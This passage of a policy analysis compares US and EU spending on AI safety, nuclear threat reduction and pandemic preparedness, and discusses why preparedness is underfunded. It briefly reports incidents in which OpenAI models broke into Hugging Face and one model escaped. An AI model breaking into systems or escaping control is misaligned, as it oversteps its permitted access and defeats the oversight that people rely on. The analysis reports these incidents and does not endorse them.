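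Others have turned this guess into a ratio to spending on AI safety research. They treat $1 billion and $10 billion as the ends of a 90 percent range on a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, and get a mean of $4.04 billion. Dividing that by an estimate of $79.8 million for AI safety research in 2023 gives about 51 to 1. The AI estimate leaves out safety work inside companies, and adding a rough figure for that reduces the ratio to about 35 to 1.

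These ratios are less exact than they look. No published calculation supports the range, and using the median of the same curve instead of the mean would lower the first ratio to 40. The nuclear figure is also broader, since it includes diplomacy, intelligence and military work, while the AI figure covers research on advanced systems. An equally broad AI figure would also include the officials who write and enforce technology rules.

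The markdown makes a large difference to the American figures. Congress enacted $2.65 billion for threat reduction at NNSA and the Pentagon in fiscal 2026, well within the worldwide range. But the NNSA programmes most relevant to war between nuclear-armed states total only about $533 million in the 2027 request, below that range.

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a 2025 open letter on the forum LessWrong, Lee compares about $800 billion of American military spending with about $0.1 billion of worldwide AI safety funding, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee argues that a government that spends 8,000 times less on AI safety than on its military must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk.

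Lee then converts that ratio into a probability. Lee assumes that the military danger to a country like the United States is no worse than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing 8 percent by the ratio of 8,000 gives 0.001 percent for AI. In the surveys Lee cites, specialist forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale at 2.1 percent, and AI experts put it at 5 to 12 percent. Even a 0.05 percent chance of being persuaded that the risk is 2 percent would contribute 0.001 percent by itself. So a government that holds the lower figure has to be at least 99.95 percent sure that most of the experts are wrong.

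The arithmetic is right, but the two sums aren't comparable. One is a single country's military budget and the other is the whole world's AI safety funding, including private donations. Using only CAISI's $10 million would raise the ratio to 80,000 to 1, and using American spending on nuclear threat reduction in place of the military budget would lower it to 237 to 1. The military budget also covers much more than preventing catastrophes on American soil. If Congress passed the Senate committee's $1,072.7 billion defence bill, Lee's ratio would rise by a third even if the government's views on AI stayed the same.

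Lee's central assumption is that spending 10 percent more on either budget would reduce the risk it addresses by a similar proportion. Readers objected to this in comments under the letter. One pointed out that a government could favor military spending simply because it thinks that spending does more for its goals, and that in a democracy nobody has to believe even that, because the budget is set by bargaining. Another said nobody had a concrete plan for what the extra AI money would buy.

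Lee replied that if a rival built drone swarms that nothing could yet stop, a country would keep funding research until it found a defence. Lee added that if there is an even chance that money reduces AI risk as well as it reduces military risk, the expected benefit is still half as large. This is a good answer to anyone who would spend almost nothing because the solution is unknown. But it doesn't justify spending anywhere near the military budget, since IFP found only $84 million a year of work for CAISI when it costed the tasks one by one.

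## What budget figures leave out

The ratios between the three budgets count only open government spending. They leave out secret intelligence work, as well as the laws, treaties and company spending cited by those who consider budgets a poor measure of what governments do. Rough figures exist for most of these. Whether the budgeted money buys any protection is a separate question.

### What the EU's legal power costs

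Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test models, and order companies to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

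The team that evaluates the models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At IFP's American figure of $350,000 per specialist, the team would cost about $12.6 million a year, slightly more than Congress gives CAISI. Three percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 is $489 million, so the largest possible fine on one company is many times the cost of the team that would build the case for it.

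It is much harder to work out what the law makes companies spend. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. But the leading developers were already doing much of this, and several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code of practice before the Commission could fine anyone. Only the extra spending counts as an effect of the law, and company accounts don't show it separately.

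The AI Office has barely used its powers so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A regulator that finds out this way has strong legal powers but too few people watching, or too few channels for hearing about incidents. More staff would help with the first problem, so the budget still matters.

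### Treaties and export controls

Nuclear inspections are cheap for what they cover. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. The agency's inspection work costs roughly €150 million a year and covers more than 180 countries. NNSA's threat reduction programmes cost more than ten times as much.

Export controls cost governments even less. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on which nuclear equipment and materials should be sold only under conditions, and the Australia Group does the same for chemical and biological goods. Neither group has inspectors. Exporters bear most of the cost because they have to apply for licences and lose some sales.

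Controls on AI chips show that a budget can be a very poor guide to the size of a policy, because it leaves out what the policy costs companies. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. For fiscal 2024, Congress had given the bureau that runs most American export controls $191 million, less than a twentieth of that charge. Within months the government said it would allow the sales again. The rule was aimed mainly at China's military and its AI industry, so it would be a stretch to count it as AI safety.

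An industry group of synthetic DNA makers has screened customers and orders at its members' expense since 2009. Membership is voluntary, and a buyer with bad intentions can look for a firm that doesn't screen.

These rules work best against people who need something from abroad. They did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. They also do little to prevent war between countries that already have large arsenals. Arms control was an inexpensive protection against such a war, but New START has expired, and no treaty now limits American and Russian long-range weapons. This weakens the argument that treaties justify a modest American budget for threat reduction.

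### What AI companies spend on safety

The best figure for a single company comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers, among other things, how the company divides its computing power. Over one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic considers this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing that runs its safety filters. It also says the share understates its safety effort because safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model.

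Turning that share into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from the company's accounts that at least 73 percent of its computing money goes on something other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73 percent were research and development, 6 percent of it would be about $390 million. If the $8.945 billion already excludes the cost of serving customers, 6 percent would be about $540 million. Doubling these half-year figures gives $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion a year, before salaries. One week may not be typical, and some of the 73 percent is probably not research, so the true figure could be well outside this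 range. But even the low estimate is nearly eighty times CAISI's $10 million.

OpenAI has not published a comparable share. In August 2026 it said that a new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, which is only the riskiest. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These delays may have cost OpenAI more than the monitoring did, but they won't appear as safety spending in anyone's accounts.

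Company money is unreliable, though. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety at these companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

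Companies also have reasons to fund the wrong mix of safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes small improvements to established techniques from exploratory work on new ones. Exploratory work has large upfront costs, and Leigh's point that safety research also benefits a company's rivals applies mainly to this kind. This is the usual argument for public research grants. A billion dollars of company money may therefore leave most of the work a government would fund undone.

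A government could instead order companies to spend more, at little cost to itself. Gan models a lab that gives 50 percent of its computing to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If a regulator wants more safety research, the computing has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new abilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety research more time but also delays what the finished system would provide. In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have had over 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk.

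Those percentages depend on assumptions about the danger and about how well safety research works, so they aren't forecasts. Customers would bear nearly all the cost, so a government could adopt a drastic policy like this without any visible change in its budget. Enforcing it would be hard because outsiders can measure how much computing a lab uses far more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.

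### How nuclear operators and vaccine makers share the cost

American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget, which is more than $900 million a year, from fees on the companies it licenses. Owners of nuclear power stations must also buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these would cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide who pays for anything above that. If AI were supervised the same way, developers would pay for CAISI, and its federal appropriation could fall to almost nothing while its staff grew.

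*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), proposes by analogy with nuclear power that AI companies devote 25 percent of their computing to safety. It puts safety at 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose, since a containment building is a known solution to a known problem and much of AI safety is still research.

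All this money protects people from accidents at power stations and from theft of nuclear material. Private companies spend almost none of their own money on preventing nuclear war, and the state pays the contractors that build warheads.

Vaccine makers invest their own money, but usually when they expect a government to buy the result. In 2020 Pfizer turned down American development money for its Covid-19 vaccine and paid for its own trials, but it had a $1.95 billion order for the first 100 million doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Moderna received about $955 million from BARDA for development and then a purchase order of about $1.5 billion. The US government also shielded both companies from most lawsuits over the vaccines. Private money therefore tends to rise with public money. When BARDA cancels a project on a disease with no commercial market, companies have little reason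 to continue alone.

### Secret spending

The US publishes the total it spends on intelligence but not what the money is for. For fiscal 2024, Congress provided $76.5 billion for the national intelligence programme and $29.8 billion for the military one. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked a detailed breakdown of the budget request for fiscal 2013. It included $6.7 billion to counter the spread of illicit weapons, nearly three times what Congress gave the National Nuclear Security Administration for nonproliferation in fiscal 2026. The figure is more than a decade old and covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, but it is still good evidence that public accounts leave out a large part of what the US spends against proliferation.

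Secret work on pandemics probably matters less to the total. A centre inside the Defense Intelligence Agency watches for foreign outbreaks, and the White House's biodefense total explicitly excluded classified work. But most of what protects people in a pandemic, such as vaccines, masks and hospital beds, has to be public to be useful.

Very little is known about secret spending on AI safety. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and protects government systems, opened an AI security centre in 2023, and its budget is secret. A year later the Commerce Department set up a task force that brought CAISI together with defence and intelligence agencies to test models. If intelligence agencies spent just 0.1 percent of the national intelligence programme on the dangers of advanced AI, that would be about $77 million, more than seven times CAISI's appropriation. Outsiders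 can't tell whether they spend more or less than that. Much of any such money would probably go to studying other countries' AI or using AI for espionage, which does little to keep an American company's model under control.

### Whether prepared countries had fewer deaths

The other complaint about budgets is that they measure money spent, not protection gained. Covid-19 offered a test of this. The Global Health Security Index, published just before the pandemic in October 2019 by two American organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their exposure to biological threats. The United States came first, with 83.5, and Britain second. Both then had some of the highest death tolls in the rich world.

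Early studies suggested that the index was useless or even misleading as a guide to how countries would fare in a pandemic. A 2020 study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' scores with their Covid-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have slightly more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a review of countries' readiness by outside experts, organised by the World Health Organization, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. Most other attempts to test the index also found that it failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

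In Europe, the correlation between index scores and deaths reversed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries with better scores were doing worse. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was minus 0.55, so countries with better scores were doing better. One reason for the change may be that the virus reached the most connected countries first.

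The death counts also had two problems. Countries with poor laboratories miss many Covid-19 deaths, so they look safer than they are. Rich, high-scoring countries have more old people, who account for most Covid-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems while holding national income constant. The table gives the results 300 days after each country's first reported case.

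| Death rate used | Change for each 10 percent rise in the index score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths as reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missed deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missed deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

The link was stronger after 100 days, at 16 percent lower, and strongest for the part of the Joint External Evaluation that scores outbreak detection. These corrections seem right in principle, but the totals for countries with poor records are themselves estimates, and the last result only just differs from no effect.

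A less encouraging 2026 study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number from any cause, which don't depend on Covid-19 diagnoses. Countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but not from 2022 to 2024. Among advanced economies and emerging economies taken separately, the link was not statistically significant in most years. Part of the apparent benefit of preparedness may therefore come from being rich, although splitting the countries into groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

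Together, the studies make it likely that preparedness saved some lives in the first two years, and they show that the early verdict was wrong. They are weaker evidence about budgets, because the index scores what a country can do and none of the studies tests what it spent. A country can buy capacity and then use it badly, as the American death toll suggests.

Countries can be compared by how well they survived a pandemic, but not by how well they survived a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. The results of nuclear threat reduction can at least be partly measured by counting the countries that hold a significant amount of weapons-usable nuclear material. More than fifty did in the early 1990s, but only 22 did by 2020, and the United States paid for much of that reduction.

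### How much of the gap the omissions could close

Counting the money that budget figures leave out greatly changes the comparison for AI. The table compares this money with the enacted fiscal 2026 budgets of NNSA's threat reduction programmes and ASPR. The company spending figure is a rough estimate, and the intelligence row is hypothetical.

| AI safety money counted | $ million a year | Threat reduction for each AI dollar | ASPR for each AI dollar |
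|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI only | 10 | $237 | $369 |
| CAISI and 0.1% of the national intelligence programme | 87 | $27 | $43 |
| CAISI and Anthropic's safety computing, low estimate | 794 | $3.00 | $4.70 |
| CAISI and Anthropic's safety computing, high estimate | 1,083 | $2.20 | $3.40 |

Adding spending by OpenAI, Google and other AI companies might close the gap. But the table favours AI, because it includes secret and private money for AI and not for the other two risks. Adding the cost of intelligence agencies' work on proliferation would put nuclear risk far ahead again.

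Company spending is evidence that the public has more protection than CAISI's budget suggests, but it is evidence of a government's priorities only where the government caused the spending, by law or by a credible threat of one. The EU can claim to have caused part of what developers spend. The US government has a much weaker claim, because no federal law requires developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, and CAISI depends on their agreement. The view that budgets are a poor measure of government priorities is therefore fairly strong for AI in Europe and weak for AI in the United States.

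The spending on nuclear risk that budget figures leave out mostly adds to a budget that was already large, even without counting warheads. Including it may well show that the government does more against terrorists and new nuclear states than NNSA's account suggests. But this spending does little to reduce the risk of war between the existing nuclear powers, where the cheapest protection has lapsed.

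Budget figures leave out less for pandemics than for nuclear risk or AI safety. Companies wait for public orders, secret work is probably a small share, and no treaty gives inspectors access to suspicious laboratories. Nothing outside the budget looks large enough to fill the shortfall ASPR estimates for vaccines, drugs and tests.

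## Why voters and shared benefits hold preparedness spending down

Political scientists often blame voters for shortfalls like the one ASPR estimates. A politician who wants to win the next election has good reason to spend on things voters notice, and voters notice a relief cheque more easily than a flood that never happened. Economists instead point out that much of the benefit of preparing goes to people who have no vote in the country that pays, because they live abroad or are not yet born.

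### What American voters rewarded

Most of the debate about voters starts from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The paper compares how each American county voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money it had received in the three years before each election. It covers nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska, which doesn't report results by county.

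Relief here means money the government paid after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness means money spent beforehand on things like flood control and firefighter training. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

Counties that often flood may differ politically from counties that don't, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time. They also adjusted for national swings, the damage the county had suffered and its previous vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

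Voters rewarded the president's party for relief that went directly to individuals, but not for relief with collective purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that reached them personally. Projects that a president started and finished within one term gained the party no more votes than longer ones, so confusion over who deserved the credit is probably not the main reason voters failed to reward preparedness. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't test whether it affected votes.

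Healy and Malhotra's best-known estimate, that $1 of preparedness saves about $15, comes from a separate calculation. They found that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that reduction is worth about $49.4 million. One percent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million, which works out to $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less. Assuming 6 percent wear and 4 percent interest a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total for all future cycles at about $15.

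Later papers often repeat the $15 without its margin of error. The uncertainty in the 0.105 percent alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average for past projects, and the next project is likely to be less urgent. But it counts only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved would add to it. It is weak evidence about pandemics, because the only health department programme in the data was an emergency fund, which Healy and Malhotra classed as relief.

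### Whether voters object to prevention

Surveys measure what people want more directly than votes do. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. The survey defined disasters to include epidemics and warned that more spending might mean higher taxes. When asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

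Gilens and colleagues then described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. They also found 11 disaster prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures put to them by legislatures, although some of the prevention votes came soon after a disaster.

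These results and Healy and Malhotra's could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what the governor had done. In a real election, few voters know what their government spent on levees, so few can reward it. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh similarly argues that a single voter has so little influence over a global danger that they gain almost nothing personally from studying it closely.

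Healy and Malhotra also found tentative evidence that voters reward preparedness spending more when it is visible. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for well-publicised local preparedness projects. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote share held up 1.9 percentage points better there than in other counties, though other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

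Voters may also doubt that preparedness works. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) ran an experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year and people already know the danger. Over six rounds, participants chose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates. They favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. When they learned that the preparedness had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Hartmann found no sign that worries about corruption explained their doubts. He also describes a Brazilian study in which voters rewarded both kinds of spending after a drought, but rewarded relief more strongly.

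Politicians may misjudge voters' views on preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than preparation for one. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says voters are unlikely to punish officials for spending on prevention if the money isn't wasted, both parties back the project and officials explain the need for it. Getting both parties to back a project is hard in Washington.

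Surveys like these probably overstate how much voters want prevention relative to everything else. Respondents wanted more spending on disasters about as much as on roads and bridges, and slightly less than on health. Wanting more spending on everything doesn't show what voters would be willing to cut.

In the 2021 survey, majorities of even the sceptical groups said the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic before Covid-19. A January 2023 YouGov poll for PAX sapiens (2023) and the Pandemic Action Network, which both campaign on the issue, found that most Americans would move some defence money to pandemic preparedness.

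Polls on AI and nuclear weapons tend not to ask about spending. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Congress could satisfy that majority with a law that added little to CAISI's budget, so the result supports the poor-measure view at least as well as the underfunding view. In a Pew survey the same year, 69 percent said the development of nuclear weapons had made the world less safe. Someone who believes that might want more threat reduction, fewer warheads or both. So there is fair evidence that Americans want more spent on pandemics, but much weaker evidence about spending on the other two risks.

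### Panic and neglect

Health specialists use "panic and neglect" to describe a cycle in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), an editorial in a Lancet journal, asks whether Covid-19 will be any different. *Building systems for preparedness* says that foreign donors follow the same pattern in poorer countries, leaving laboratories and disease monitoring without steady funding.

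Some of the fall in spending after an outbreak is sensible, because emergency wards are no longer needed once the disease has gone. But cutting preparation for the next outbreak does harm. Research funding is a useful test of whether governments keep preparing, because a project that starts after an outbreak mostly helps with later ones.

SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, fits the cycle. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* found that scientists' interest dropped drastically once such epidemics subsided. Coronaviruses received $0.5 billion, less than 0.5%, of the $105 billion in public and charitable grants for infectious disease research between 2000 and 2017, according to *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*.

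Ebola research kept more of its money. Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016), in *Ebola research funding*, counted $1.035 billion for Ebola and the related Marburg virus from 1997 to April 2015, with 42 percent of it awarded in 2014 and 2015, during the West African epidemic. That leaves an average of about $35 million a year before the epidemic. Gavi's *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X* reports another count, which puts Ebola research at $594 million in 2015 and around $360 million in 2018. Funding had fallen by two fifths but was still perhaps ten times the old average, although the two counts use different methods. The epidemic had led funders to prepare for Ebola, but in 2018 they spent $41 million on coronaviruses, one of which caused the next pandemic.

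An Oxford-run database of public and charitable awards gives yearly figures for Covid-19. *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used it to track coronavirus vaccine funding. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* (Furst, Antonio and colleagues, 2026) covered research funding for many diseases, including "Disease X".

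| New research awards worldwide, $ million | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coronavirus vaccines (approximate before 2025) | 3,400 | 2,100 | 500 | 500 | 110 | 35 |
| Vaccines meant to work against many coronaviruses or future variants | – | – | 199 | 99 | 35 | 26 |
| Disease X (upper estimate) | 212 | 134 | 327 | 572 | 390 | 160 |

The database counts all of a multi-year award in the year it starts, which exaggerates both the peak and the fall. It also leaves out company money. Researchers had working vaccines by the end of 2020, so the drop in the top row is partly due to their success. The second row is harder to excuse, because those vaccines are for the next coronavirus, and American funders awarded nothing for them in 2025.

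Spending on unknown pathogens ("Disease X") peaked three years after Covid-19 appeared, then fell by 72 percent in two years. Flu is an exception to the general decline. New awards for most subtypes, including H5, rose to about $46 million each in 2025, up from between $5 million and $20 million in earlier years.

In the United States, federal funding for public health prevention and emergency preparedness similarly fell before Covid-19, from $3,644 million in 2014, the year of the Ebola epidemic, to $2,541 million in 2019, according to *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*. Ordinary disease prevention has done better, as *Does the health system model shape prevention?* found that its share of health spending rose in 15 of 22 countries between 2004 and 2023, though it stayed small everywhere.

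A crisis can also move money from one danger to another. By Healy and Malhotra's count, American preparedness spending on natural disasters fell after the attacks of September 2001, from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Including new grants to fire departments, mostly meant for terrorism preparedness, the total rose to $3.55.

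Fading public concern explains only part of the cycle. After Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. Less than two years later, 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, although the two polls worded the question differently. But when Gilens and colleagues repeated their national survey in 2023, average support for more prevention spending had fallen by only 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. Spending on coronavirus vaccine research fell much further than public support for prevention.

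Nuclear war between major powers and an AI catastrophe have never happened, so no disaster has yet prompted a surge of money for preventing either. Smaller incidents may prompt some spending. Obernolte cited the escape of an OpenAI model in arguing for a larger CAISI, but neither chamber of Congress has approved the money.

### Why each country pays too little

A global public good benefits people in every country. Nobody can exclude others from it, and one country's use leaves no less for the rest. Smallpox eradication is a standard example, and Leigh puts human survival in the same category. A country that reduces the risks to survival pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

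In an invented example, five countries of equal size can build a network that spots new pathogens early. Each stage costs $100 million and is worth less than the one before, because the first stage already catches the most obvious outbreaks.

| Stage | Cost, $ million | Worth to each country, $ million | Worth to all five, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 600 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 300 |
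| 3 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 75 |

Together, the countries would gain most by building four stages. A country deciding alone will pay for the first stage if nobody else does, since its own benefit of $120 million exceeds the $100 million cost, but it won't pay for the second. The network therefore stops at one stage, and the five countries miss $625 million of benefits that would have cost them $300 million. This happens even though none of them has misjudged its own interests or thinks pandemics are unimportant.

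The countries could agree to split the cost of four stages. Each would pay $80 million and gain $245 million. But if one country stopped paying and the others dropped the fourth stage, that country would save $80 million and lose only $25 million. The agreement therefore needs some way to punish a country that stops paying.

If one of the five were twice as large, with twice as much to lose, the second stage would be worth $120 million to it and it would build two stages by itself. Free riding should therefore be worst among small countries. That makes it a poor explanation for CAISI's budget, because the United States has a larger economy than Britain and most of the leading AI companies, yet spends far less on its testing centre as a share of GDP. Nobody in the budget debate has argued for leaving the testing of American models to Britain, though the US government might be content to do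 so.

Voters seem to care whether other countries share the cost. *Building mass support for global pandemic* (2022) found that Americans wanted vaccines for their own country first, but would still support a major American role in global recovery if the cost at home stayed moderate and other countries paid their share.

### Total effort, the weakest state and the most capable state

In the example, every country's money adds to the same network. Some other protections depend on the least careful country, and others depend on a single country that can do the job for everyone.

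| Protection depends on | Pandemics | Nuclear risk | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | Vaccine factories, stockpiles | Funding international inspections | General safety research |
| The weakest state | Stopping an outbreak where it starts, screening DNA orders | Guarding weapons material, avoiding a mistaken launch | Restraining the least careful developer |
| One capable state | Designing the first vaccine | Inventing better detectors | Finding a reliable method of control, testing models |

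When protection depends on the weakest state, a rich country gains little by spending more at home and should pay for improvements abroad. The United States does this when it buys radiation detectors for foreign border posts. The President's request to cut that programme is hard to justify by pointing to free-riding, because American cities benefit directly. When one capable state can protect everyone, the largest country often has reason to pay for everything, and a small country that budgets nothing for the work may be acting sensibly.

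In a pandemic, a country without laboratories can let an outbreak spread, one good research team can design the vaccine, and many factories have to produce it. Countries are likely to free ride most on factories and stockpiles.

Protection against war between nuclear-armed states depends mostly on whichever of the nine does least to prevent it, because any one of them could start it. Extra spending by the other eight would do little to change that. A country's nuclear weapons may protect its allies, but its rivals see them as a threat, so deterrence isn't a public good for the whole world.

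Nobody yet knows whether a reliable way to control advanced AI systems would be cheap to copy. If it is, one government or company could find it, publish it and protect everyone. If it is expensive or slows developers down, safety will depend on whichever developer is least willing to use it, and a well-funded institute in one country won't be enough. Only a few countries have leading AI developers, which should make an agreement easier than it is for pandemics, where nearly every country matters.

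### People who cannot vote

Leigh's argument about future generations goes beyond free riding. People in other countries can bargain over who pays, but people not yet born cannot, so their interests affect a budget only as far as living people care about them.

The size of the gap this creates depends on a moral question that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. On the total view, the sum of wellbeing is what matters, so extinction also destroys the value of every good life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. Leigh leans towards the total view. He also thinks it is a mistake to discount future lives, treating them as worth less each year, as is usually done with future benefits. At 5 percent a year, one life today would count for more than 8 billion lives five hundred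 years from now.

This argument implies that every government spends too little on preventing extinction, but not that future people's lack of votes explains today's budgets. Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their calculation and still find that the United States spends too little. Covid-19 killed people who could vote, and Congress still let much of the pandemic money lapse afterwards. Future people's lack of votes probably matters most for dangers that could end humanity, and least for an ordinary pandemic, where living voters already have enough at stake to want more preparation than they get.

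## How budget procedure and organised interests keep money in place

Even if most voters wanted more preparation, Congress would have no vote in which to weigh a vaccine stockpile against warheads or AI tests. It splits the annual budget into twelve appropriations bills, and a separate subcommittee in each chamber drafts each one. Threat reduction, pandemic preparedness and AI testing fall mainly under three different bills, so the members who decide on one seldom have to consider the other two.

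### Three bills with different rivals

NNSA's money is in the Energy and Water bill, alongside river works and energy research. ASPR's is in the Labor and Health bill, with medical research and schools. CAISI gets its money through NIST, in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, where NIST competes with agencies such as NASA and the FBI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the bill's funding at $24.9 billion for NASA, $11.5 billion for the FBI and $1.1 billion for NIST.

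Each subcommittee works under a ceiling set by the full committee. In the Senate, the 2027 ceiling is $81.1 billion for Commerce, Justice and Science. For Labor and Health it is $209.9 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The Commerce, Justice and Science subcommittee could cut the FBI and give the money to CAISI, but not to vaccines. Only the full committee could do that, by changing the ceilings, and it works in billions of dollars, so CAISI's budget is too small to show up.

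A tight ceiling explains ASPR's shortfall much better than CAISI's. Closing the gap that ASPR estimates for vaccines, drugs and tests would cost about $11 billion a year, or 5 percent of the Labor and Health ceiling. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would take less than a tenth of 1 percent of the bill that funds it. The subcommittee can also find money for a small office when it wants to. Its 2027 bill includes $414.2 million for the bureau that runs export controls, more than double what Congress gave it for 2024.

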